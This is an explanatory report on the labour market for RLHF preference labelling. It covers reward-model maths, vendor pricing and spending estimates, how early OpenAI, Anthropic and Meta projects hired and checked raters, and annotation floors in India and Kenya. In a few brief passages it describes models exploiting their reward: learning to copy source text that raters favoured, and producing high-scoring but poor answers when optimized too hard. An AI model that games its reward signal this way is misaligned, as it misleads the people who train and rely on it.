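# Who rates AI answers: managed floors, crowd platforms and the labour market for human feedback

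## What preference labelling is and how the work reaches a rater

Preference labelling means judging which of two or more answers from an AI model is best. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use these judgements to train the models behind their chatbots and coding assistants. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this, it writes fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's choices between answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

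The people who make the choices are called raters. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also lists annotator, labeller, crowdworker, microworker and online freelancer, and treats these names as largely interchangeable. Most raters work for outside firms rather than the company whose model they judge. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a market researcher's figure that outside providers do 69% of all data labelling. Some of these firms run managed floors with shifts and supervisors, while others run crowd platforms where contractors take whatever tasks are available.

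### One comparison, from prompt to training

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys what five large developers have published about this kind of training and outlines the usual steps. The developer first decides what behaviour it wants, which in all the projects surveyed was essentially helpful, harmless and truthful answers. It then chooses what raters will do, selects and trains them, collects their judgements, filters out the bad ones and trains the model on the rest.

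In an invented example, an online shop asks a model to write to a customer whose parcel is a week late, and tells it that the parcel will now arrive on Thursday. The model produces two answers. Answer A apologises in three sentences and gives the date. Answer B is longer and warmer, and promises a refund that the shop never mentioned. A rater reads both side by side with the project's guidelines open, picks A, and types that B offers money the shop has not agreed to pay.

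The vendor, the firm that sells the judgement to the developer, now checks it. It may show the same pair to a second rater who cannot see the first choice. If the second rater picks B for its tone, a reviewer compares both raters' reasons with the guidelines and confirms A, because the guidelines put accuracy above warmth. Vendors also have cheaper checks. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* mentions gold tasks (items placed in the queue whose correct answer the vendor already knows) and calibration rounds, in which reviewers compare their standards. A judgement that passes the developer's checks is a usable label.

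The developer uses many thousands of such labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. A formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and only the difference between the scores matters. The formula is older than language models: the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model to make its loss as small as possible. For a label in which the rater chose A, the loss is

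loss = −ln σ(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that A is preferred, and the loss is 0.37. If the reviewer had sided with the second rater and the label favoured B, the loss would have been 1.17. A label shifts the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.31 when the label favours A and 0.69 when it favours B, so the label that contradicts the model's prediction moves the scores more than twice as far. Once a reward model is mostly right, a careless label therefore does more harm than a careful one does good, which is one reason buyers pay for checking.

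Disagreement among raters also affects the scores. If three raters in four prefer A, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.75, which means a score difference of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). If nine in ten prefer A, the best difference doubles to 2.2. These figures are the same whether the dissenting raters were tired or preferred a warmer letter.

In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score produces high-scoring answers that read badly. Some developers skip the reward model and fine-tune directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Chalkidis also notes a growing reliance on models instead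 of people to compare answers.

Raters produce more than comparisons. A demonstration is an ideal answer that the rater writes from scratch for the model to imitate. A rewrite is a flawed model answer that the rater has corrected. In a safety rating, the rater marks whether an answer is harmful or breaks the developer's policy. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, by which a person or a model grades an answer. A training environment is a simulated workplace or piece of software in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Programming needs the least human judgement of this kind, since a computer can check whether code runs. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the trade from 凤凰网, points out that no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write one.

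### From the developer to the rater

The process starts when a developer notices that its model does something badly. Someone then has to turn that weakness into a task, write the instructions, find people who can do the work, and return the results in time for the next round of training. The developer may do the first two jobs itself and outsource the others, or outsource all four.

The buyer pays the vendor by the usable label, by the rater's hour or by the project. Buteau argues that buyers go wrong when they compare hourly rates, because a $40-an-hour rater whose work passes can cost less than a $12-an-hour rater whose work needs redoing. In an invented example, both raters finish four labels an hour and review costs $3 a label. If all of the $40 rater's labels pass, each usable label costs $13. The $12 rater costs $24 an hour with review, so each usable label costs $12 if half the labels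 pass and $24 if a quarter do. The $12 rater is therefore more expensive only when fewer than about 46% of their labels pass. A pass rate that low would be very poor on easy comparisons, but it is plausible for an untrained rater on questions in tax law or oncology.

The vendor earns money by finding raters, running the software they work in and checking what they produce. Mercor, a marketplace for professionals, charges an hourly finder's fee and matching rate for the work of its expert contractors, according to *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*. It pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to company financial documents that 茄子 (2026) describes in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

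Many vendors pay others to find raters or take on part of the work. A recruiter typically earns a fee for each person it brings. A staffing agency puts the rater on its payroll and adds a margin to each hour worked. A subcontractor takes over a whole block of work with its own supervisors and charges by the label or by the seat. A company's role in this chain can change. Mercor was a staffing agency when Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, asked it for 1,200 engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*, a report from December 2025. Mercor now sells directly to developers.

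Every link takes a share. If a developer pays $60 for an hour of work, the vendor keeps a third and an agency keeps 15% of the remainder, the rater gets $34. (These figures are invented too, apart from the vendor's third, which is roughly Mercor's.)

Workers can find it hard to see which companies stand between them and the buyer. 凤凰网 describes a former content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. A company called Crossing Hurdles had placed the advertisement, but the link led to Mercor. When Mercor later hired her, she joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, which other workers then reviewed. Her managers called the buyer only "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over.

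Distance from the buyer affects the labels as well as the worker. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients of outsourced data work in Latin America. They found that clients passed their own way of classifying the world to workers through the instructions, and that poverty and dependence on the income discouraged workers from questioning those instructions. The study covered data work in general, before chatbot work came to dominate it, but the same difficulty applies to preference labelling. A rater who finds a guideline ambiguous has to either guess or send a question up through two or three companies, and guessing is quicker, which matters when the project pays by the task.

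### Managed floors and crowd platforms

Five questions separate the two main ways of organising raters. The table gives the answers for a pure case of each.

| Question | Managed floor | Crowd platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the rater? | The vendor, a subcontractor or a staffing agency | Nobody: the rater is an independent contractor |
| What does the rater's pay cover? | Scheduled hours | Finished tasks, or time logged on tasks |
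| Who assigns the task? | A team leader | Software that opens a queue to anyone who qualifies |
| How does the vendor check quality? | Supervisors and a quality team review work and talk to the rater | Hidden test items, agreement with other raters and automatic scores |
| Who bears the cost of idle time? | The employer | The rater |

Miceli and Posada studied both kinds, an outsourcing company in Argentina and three platforms that operated in Venezuela. Managers ran the outsourcing company, while algorithms did most of the managing on the platforms. They write that outsourcing companies charge much more per piece, but many clients prefer them because they expect better data from specialised staff they can talk to directly.

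The cost of idle time explains part of the price gap. Suppose a rater earns $10 an hour and the queue holds enough work for 60% of a 40-hour week. An employer on a managed floor pays $400 for 24 hours of actual rating, or $16.67 per productive hour. A platform pays only for the 24 hours, so the same work costs it $240, or 40% less, and the rater loses the other $160. A floor manager therefore wants steady orders or a minimum payment from the client, while a platform can sign up far more people than it has work for at little cost. American raters complain about waiting for work and unpaid training time in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity.

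Real firms seldom match one column on all five questions. Even the first question doesn't separate them well, because Miceli and Posada describe both outsourcing companies and platforms as treating workers as independent contractors.

A hypothetical vendor needs nurses to compare answers to medical questions. It signs up 200 of them as independent contractors at $50 an hour, as a crowd platform might. But it also expects 20 hours a week from each nurse and puts them in teams, with a team leader who hands out the tasks and holds a weekly call about mistakes. Software scores each nurse's agreement rate, and a senior nurse reviews the disputed pairs. One week the tasks run out after 12 hours and the vendor pays only for those 12, so each nurse earns $400 less than she had planned on. The nurses are supervised like workers on a managed floor but bear the financial risk of working on a crowd platform.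 Katya's job was a similar mixture. She had hourly pay, a supervisor and monitoring software on her computer, but no promise that the work would last the week.

For this reason, "floor" and "crowd" are most useful as descriptions of particular answers to the five questions. A firm's label for itself shows very little about which answers apply. A rater can probably learn most about what the job will be like from the answer about idle time. The question about quality checks matters most to the developer.

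### How much developers spend

Nobody publishes a reliable total number of annotators. Smart and colleagues note that statistics on annotators are often proprietary, and developers disclose little about the human work involved in training their models. The only available figures are a few estimates from people close to the industry.

The highest spending estimate comes from *Feeding the machine*, which reports rough figures from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. Lu, citing TIME, gives about $1 billion a year for each major developer, or $5 billion for five of them. In mid-2026, willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* put total spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' in-house work, but gave no method. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American vendors,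 according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

In-house labelling may account for some of the gap between $7 billion and $10 billion. If outside providers do 69% of the labelling and receive the same share of spending, $7 billion spent on them implies about $10 billion in total. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the figures come from different years and the 69% covers every kind of labelling.

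A larger source of confusion is the difference between gross and net revenue. Gross revenue is everything the client pays, and net revenue is what the vendor has left after paying the raters. When two-thirds of the money goes to contractors, $9 billion of gross revenue becomes $3 billion net, and people can call either number "the size of the market". Adding up vendors' gross revenue also double-counts payments from one vendor to another, as it would have when Scale AI went to Mercor for engineers.

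Estimates also differ in what they count as labelling. Lu quotes Grand View Research's figure of $3.77 billion for data collection and labelling in 2024, growing 28.4% a year, which implies about $6.2 billion for 2026. That presumably includes work such as outlining pedestrians in street photographs for self-driving cars. Without image work, the remainder looks too small compared with what vendors of chatbot data say they earn.

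Young companies often quote annual revenue as their latest month multiplied by twelve. On that basis, Mercor was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, 茄子 reports. But The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that it billed $614 million in the first half of the year, which doubles to about $1.2 billion.

The vendors' figures add up to about $6.3 billion, which gives a rough check on the totals. This counts $2 billion for Mercor, the $2 billion that Scale AI expected for 2025, and nearly $1 billion for Handshake, a former student job site, as The Information reports. It also counts $1 billion or more for Surge AI and $300 million for Turing, which Buteau cites from Reuters. The sum mixes yearly figures with annualised monthly ones, includes money from some customers who do not build large models, and leaves out dozens of smaller firms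 and most of the managed floors.

However, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2026 included only $500 million for training data, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Model makers paid Mercor alone more than that in six months. Either other developers spend much more than OpenAI, or OpenAI records some of its payments for human work under another heading.

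In 2026, developers will pay outside vendors an estimated $5 billion to $10 billion, gross, for human judgements and the tasks built around them, with $7 billion a reasonable middle figure. If every vendor passed on two-thirds of that to raters, as Mercor does, raters would receive $3 billion to $7 billion. The share is probably lower where a subcontractor or agency sits between the vendor and the rater.

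Whether spending on human data is large depends on the comparison. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* puts vendors' 2024 revenues at about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. This ratio overstates the relative cost of human data, because it compares the vendors' income from all customers with the final training runs of a few released models, and omits data centres and earlier experiments. The paper's case studies assume a price of $100 for an expert label. At that price, having people label all 140,000 training examples behind MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, would have cost $14 million, against about $500,000 for the computing. At $10 a label, it would still have cost nearly three times as much as the computing.

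## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta bought their first preference data

The early buyers of preference data were research teams that recruited a few dozen raters and wrote up the details. Between 2020 and 2023, the collections they described grew from about 65,000 comparisons to 1.4 million. A team can buy 65,000 comparisons as a one-off, but the 1.4 million came from buying more labels almost every week, each time for a newer model.

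### OpenAI's summaries

OpenAI bought preference data from Scale AI for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early purchase that went badly. The researchers described the task to a small group that Scale trusted, and Scale collected items on which several of the group agreed, to use as benchmarks. The project discarded work from raters who did poorly on quality-control questions. Even so, the raters often disagreed with the researchers and tended to prefer summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy. When two raters each chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they picked the same one 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

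Benchmarks of this kind can't detect a misunderstanding that the trusted raters share. If they all think a good summary repeats the original wording, people who agree with them will score higher.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this with two changes. They sent raters large batches of comparisons and retrained the model between batches, where the earlier project had trained continuously. They also kept in close contact with the raters, whom they had hired only because they couldn't do enough comparisons alone. The researchers defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged to be good, so a rater with different taste, however consistent, was making mistakes and needed someone to explain why.

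The researchers compared many summaries themselves before they drafted instructions. They recruited raters through Upwork, a freelancing website, and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour, not by the comparison. New raters went through paid training, in which they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement stayed on. For each pair, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale. The team also ran a shared chat room, held office hours, made occasional video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. Many of these raters were freelancers, but their working conditions were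 much like those on a managed floor.

On a sample of pairs that both groups judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so raters probably weren't better than researchers at predicting another researcher's choice. Across the whole training set, estimated agreement between raters and researchers was lower, at 73%. Researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the most difficult pairs, but on about 95% of pairs they had discussed.

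When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters per pair, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If each rater were right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The smaller gain suggests that raters shared some misreadings, or that some pairs had no clear answer. Five points did not justify tripling the labour, so the team usually bought one label per pair. It also found that dropping the raters with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model.

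### Forty contractors for InstructGPT

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted raters to judge answers to almost anything the company's customers typed, including violent, sexual or political requests. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were forerunners of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It kept the group small so that it could communicate closely with contractors who were doing the task full-time.

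In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to a prompt, wrote answers to delicate requests, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI could not legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it used the last part to assemble a team that covered a broad range of topics and groups. The pass marks were about 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average of about six out of seven for the written answers. The final choice was partly subjective.

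The contractors first had to write prompts as well as answers, because few customers were yet giving OpenAI's models plain instructions. The first stage of training used about 13,000 prompts with written answers. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. A third set of 31,000 customer prompts needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

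For each of those 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt produced between six and 36 comparisons, and the total must lie between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. However, 36 pairs from one ranking are worth much less than 36 separate judgements, because a single misreading of the prompt can spoil all of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. Counts of "comparisons" from different projects are therefore a poor guide to how much labour each project bought.

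Raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired a held-out group from the same vendors, who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed 77.3% of the time. The margins of error are 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The held-out group only evaluated models, and the answers it saw may have differed more clearly in quality, so the difference doesn't show that screening made agreement worse.

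In a second check, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned the habits of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained the model on labels from four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training data. Most of what the model had learned therefore applied to new raters, at least those hired in the same way.

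Ratings also depended on the instructions. When collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluations it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater comparing the same two answers could therefore correctly prefer one under the first instructions and the other under the second. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect the preferences of the raters, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who wrote the guidelines.

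### Anthropic's crowd of thirty

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one.

Anthropic began on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd platform that pays by the task, and invited workers in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification. Workers from the general and international pools seemed to produce much worse data, though Anthropic based this on spot checks and made no systematic comparison. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic reviewed their conversations, kept the workers who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, and invited them to a Slack channel. It later hired more people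 through Upwork and vetted them in a similar way. The regular team had around 30 people, half from each platform, and a larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers did occasional tasks.

A rater chatted with the model about any topic. At each turn the model produced two replies, and the rater chose the more helpful and honest one to continue with. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The two tasks produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

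Anthropic paid the Upwork half of its regular team by the hour and the Mechanical Turk half by the task. In a typical week the Mechanical Turk half produced 80% to 85% of the team's comparisons, or four to almost six times as many per person as the Upwork half. Bai and colleagues write that the Mechanical Turk workers produced more because they chose to take on more work and because pay by the task encouraged quicker conversations. The researchers found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people on hourly pay. When a new version of the model answered slowly, workers paid by the task earned less per hour until they complained and Anthropic raised the rate.

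Anthropic checked the quality of raters' writing, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not filter raters by how often they agreed with other people. It had tried having them review each other's conversations, but those who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because the better reply was harder to pick, so a filter would have removed some of the most useful raters. Frequent changes to the model also made scores from different weeks hard to compare.

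The researchers later measured how often they agreed with the raters on about 320 comparisons and got roughly 63%, which they called poor. The gap between this and the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reported is larger than it looks, because random choices would agree 50% of the time. If the researcher's choice is the right answer and a label matches it with probability p, the number of labels needed to average out the noise is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)². By that measure, a buyer needs about 4.3 labels at 63% to replace one at 77%.

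The comparison is unfair to Anthropic's raters in some ways, because open conversation is harder to judge than short summaries, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 examples were unusually difficult. But the raters often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. Even so, a model trained on the data wrote replies that raters preferred to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution against reading much into that result.

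### Meta's weekly batches

Anthropic's last 22,000 comparisons came from models that it updated roughly every week for about five weeks. Meta ran the same kind of cycle for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, more than Anthropic's entire 2022 collection.

Meta had planned to rely more on answers written by raters, but stopped collecting them after 27,540. Researchers had examined 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the raters', so comparing answers became a better use of raters' time. A rater wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Raters followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and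 safety.

Meta used the strength of the preference in training by subtracting a margin, m, inside the reward model's loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In one version, m was 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better or unsure". For the two answers about the late parcel, which scored 1.2 and 0.4, a rating of "significantly better" raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the rater saw a large difference. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

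Meta needed a new batch each week because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Suppose an early model often ignores part of the question. Raters prefer answers that cover everything, and the reward model learns to score those answers higher. After training, the new model nearly always covers everything, and its answers now differ in factual accuracy. The old labels contain little information about accuracy, so the reward model may score a correct answer and a false one about equally, and further training against those scores can make the model worse. To fix this, people have to rate the new model's answers.

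The work also got harder with each round. As the answers improved, raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when one answer was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the difference was negligible. Conversations also grew longer, and the average comparison went from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last (a token is a short word or part of a longer one).

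The table shows the staffing this schedule would require if a comparison took six minutes and a rater worked 35 productive hours a week. Those two figures are invented, but the batch sizes and text lengths come from Meta.

| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Tokens per comparison | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 | 16 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 604 | 141 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 | 391 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 | 712 |

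The true increase was probably different, because experienced raters work faster and longer conversations take more time. Meta says its batches grew because new raters joined and existing ones became more efficient.

A buyer on this schedule can't spread the work evenly over the year. Raters can't work ahead because next week's model doesn't exist yet, and labels that arrive a month late describe a model the developer has already replaced. The developer therefore needs a large group of trained people who are free whenever a new model is ready. If the model in the last row were a week late, raters would have about 25,000 fewer hours of work that week. At $15 an hour (also invented), a managed floor would pay about $374,000 in wages for idle time, while raters on a crowd platform would lose that income.

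Old labels kept some value. Meta continued to train its reward models on earlier batches and on public datasets, including Anthropic's, and saw no harm from the public data. The models' accuracy was still rising as Meta added comparisons, which gave it a reason to buy more besides the need for fresh ones.

Candidates had to pass four tests to join the programme. The first lasted 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing, and candidates needed 90% on its opening part. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, they graded and ranked answers that Meta's team had already judged, and had to agree with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote at least six answers, which Meta graded by hand. A separate team of content managers then approved,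 corrected or rejected the raters' work. Repeating this screening is expensive, which is another reason to keep raters between batches. Meta also noticed that model performance differed markedly depending on which vendor or platform supplied the data.

Meta kept the basic arrangement for its next generation of models but asked more of each rater. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that raters received several models after each round, some with particular strengths such as programming, and that two different models answered each prompt. Some prompts also had an edited answer, which ranked above both originals. Three ranked answers yield three pairs instead of one, but rewriting an answer takes longer than choosing one and requires someone who could have written it. Anthropic had given its Upwork raters a similar option in 2022, which accounted for less than a tenth of the data from that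 phase.

Llama 3 also depended more directly on new labels. Meta trained its reward model on all its preference data, but it used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes the language model directly on pairs of answers.

### A local firm for Safe RLHF

Universities faced the same choice between platforms and firms, with much less money. At Peking University, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a model that was both helpful and safe. In *Safe RLHF*, they thought that asking raters only which answer was better would confuse them. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but less safe than a refusal. Raters who can give only one verdict have to decide which quality matters more, and they may decide differently.

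The project therefore broke the judgement into parts. A rater first checked each of two answers against 14 categories of harm and could mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The rater then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each pair yielded two safety labels and two comparisons, and the researchers trained a separate model on each kind of judgement. They repeated the process for three rounds, using new answers from the latest model each time. By the second round the model handled most of the original safety prompts well, so the researchers attacked it themselves to find new weaknesses for raters to judge.

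The team considered Mechanical Turk and Upwork but chose a local annotation firm, which it could oversee more closely. The choice suits the task. Anthropic could let raters follow their own idea of helpfulness, but 14 definitions of harm are only useful if all raters interpret them the same way, so someone has to teach the definitions and settle borderline cases. Experiments can test whether closer oversight produces better labels.

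### What developers disclose now

Even the detailed early papers left out basic information about the raters. Meta's appendix on annotation for Llama 2 gives the pass marks for all four entry tests, but not how many raters there were, where they lived, what they earned or who employed them. OpenAI published surveys of its raters' age, gender, education and ethnicity in 2020 and 2022, but only 21 people answered the first and 19 the second. Anthropic published a similar survey in 2022.

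Developers disclosed less in later documents. Chalkidis checked the public papers and system cards (the reports that developers publish alongside a new model) for six families of models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, against ten questions. Most developers explained what form their preference labels took, such as a choice between two answers, but gave limited information about how they selected and trained raters, how raters' backgrounds might affect the results, and how they chose prompts and filtered the labels. In the more recent documents, developers did not disclose how they collected human feedback, which Chalkidis regards as a way of hiding the labour involved. Trade secrecy is another plausible motive, since a good set of labels gives its owner an advantage over competitors.

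The early research papers have therefore remained important sources. For GPT-3.5, Chalkidis's survey relies on the InstructGPT paper. For the first version of Claude, it uses Anthropic's 2022 research papers because no other documentation was available.

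## Annotation floors in Nairobi and India

Most public knowledge of managed floors comes from researchers and reporters who talked to the workers, because developers publish little about them. Two studies of Indian offices describe the daily routine. An investigation of Sama, a labelling company with an office in Nairobi, reports the hourly price that the client paid, which is much more rarely made public.

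Hardly any of these workers compared chatbot answers. The Indian annotators mostly labelled images and video, and the Kenyans labelled harmful text for a safety filter. The accounts are still useful because shifts, targets and layers of review depend little on what workers are labelling. Accuracy scores are the main exception, because two careful people will nearly always agree on whether a photograph contains a traffic light but often disagree about which of two answers is better.

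### Hiring and training

For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled road scenes for self-driving cars. They also interviewed 10 people who managed annotation work in several countries and 12 engineers and researchers who relied on labelled data. The interviews ran from December 2020 to July 2021.

All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology. Their employers required a degree but no experience, and managers described similar hiring in Nepal, Kenya and the Philippines. One manager said a degree was a quick way to screen for English and computer skills. Candidates also took programming tests in languages such as C and Java, although none of the 25 had to write code as an annotator. One woman said that companies preferred newcomers for long projects because they cost less, and had hired experienced people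 only for a two-month project.

Orientation usually took two weeks and taught recruits to use the labelling software on sample data. Each new project then began with a few days of training on the client's guidelines, often under the team lead, who could also pass on tricks that the manuals left out. One annotator had needed two weeks to work out the keyboard shortcuts by himself. When a client was in a hurry, some companies skipped the project training, and people who joined halfway through learned by sitting next to a colleague.

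### Shifts, targets and scores

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studies two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities. Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours there between June and August 2022, sitting beside annotators and attending training sessions and team meetings. She spoke with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers. A separate headquarters in Bangalore won the contracts and passed the work to the centres.

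Annotators on large projects worked in teams of eight to ten under a team lead, who reported to a manager, who dealt with the client. Clients bought the work through either a volume contract, which covered a fixed number of tasks, such as 50,000 a day, or a headcount contract, which covered a fixed number of people, such as 75 full-time annotators. If tasks run short, the client pays for the idle time under a headcount contract, and the vendor pays for it under a volume contract.

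One headcount project employed nearly 100 people to support shops without cashiers. When a shop's software lost track of a customer or misread a basket, an annotator in India watched the video and corrected the bill. Every week, the client sent a new headcount for three nine-hour shifts covering the full 24 hours. It generally wanted the most people between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., when North American shops were busy. Annotators had six days off a month, not necessarily at weekends or two in a row, so each was available on about 80% of days. At that rate, keeping 80 seats filled takes 100 people, without allowing for illness.

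On most projects, annotators recorded in a shared spreadsheet how many tasks they finished each hour. One team lead told annotators they could go to lunch only if they had completed 25 tasks in the past hour. The counts were also useful for spotting problems, because a sudden drop could mean the software had slowed down or someone had misunderstood the instructions. Another team lead watched for slow mornings because they led to rushed afternoons full of mistakes. In the shop project, where tasks arrived unevenly, managers instead compared each person's average time per task with a baseline agreed with the client, and marked the result green or red.

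Every time a reviewer changed an annotator's answer, the centre recorded an error against the annotator. Managers gave each annotator a single rating from 1 to 4 based on speed, accuracy and "goodwill". Goodwill covered whether the annotator followed instructions, helped teammates, adapted to changes and avoided unplanned leave.

The companies in the study by Wang and colleagues usually had three layers of review. A quality analyst checked every label, a senior analyst checked a random sample, and the project manager made a final check before delivery. The companies had one analyst for every four or five annotators. On one woman's team, each annotator had a daily target of 65 images and each analyst had a target of 250, so an analyst could keep up with about four annotators. Scripts caught simpler problems such as missing labels. Rejected work went back to the annotator the next morning,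 and redoing it did not count towards that day's target.

After these checks, accuracy was typically around 98%, and some companies demanded 100%. Those figures would make little sense for preference comparisons. OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs of summaries, so raters held to 98% would have to be more consistent than the people who wrote the instructions. The vendor would have to accept a lower figure or get the client to write guidelines that settled almost every close case.

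A strict accuracy score also encourages people to avoid hard items. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe an annotator who couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game. Several coworkers were unsure too, and one told her to press "skip" because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture. The client lost an item that might have exposed a gap in its categories. On a preference project, raters who skipped difficult pairs would leave the developer with the easy ones, which its reward model probably scores correctly already.

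The scoring system also treated each answer as one person's work, but annotators constantly leaned over to ask their neighbours. In the shop project, three or four once worked together on a single bill, each following a different child through the aisles while an adult put back the items the children had grabbed. Such help probably improves the labels, but when two raters have discussed an item, their answers are no longer independent, so their agreement rate is misleading.

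### Who sets the pace

Before a new kind of task began, some annotators at the two centres worked on a sample for about an hour. The manager proposed their average as the target, and work started only after the client accepted it. On one mapping project, the team measured 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70, which would have cut the time per task from 72 seconds to as little as 51. A senior manager complained that clients ignored fatigue, since people can't keep up the pace of a one-hour trial all day for weeks.

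Managers had limited ability to refuse clients because they wanted more work from them. One client had started with five annotators in 2012 and was paying for more than 1,500 ten years later. The shop project's client did not pay for reviewers, so the centre checked every task at its own expense. It then showed the client its 99.5% accuracy, hoping the client would start paying for the checks.

Wang and colleagues found that employers also raised daily targets themselves, commonly as soon as most annotators could meet them. The woman with the target of 65 images had started at 30, then moved to 40 and 50. On a fixed salary, going from 30 to 65 cuts the wage cost per image by 54%. Annotators typically spent eight to ten hours a day on tasks, and none received overtime pay. One annotator said the target was the same for drawing boxes around objects as for labelling every pixel of an image,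 which takes far longer.

New instructions came down the same chain, from the client to the project lead and then to the annotators. One client rejected finished work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, which the original guidelines had not mentioned. An annotator pointed out that the difference did not matter where a fence stood between the car and the roadside. Nobody acted on his comment, and making it only made him look lazy. Only one of the 25 annotators described a suggestion that a client had adopted, a magnifying-glass icon for enlarging small images.

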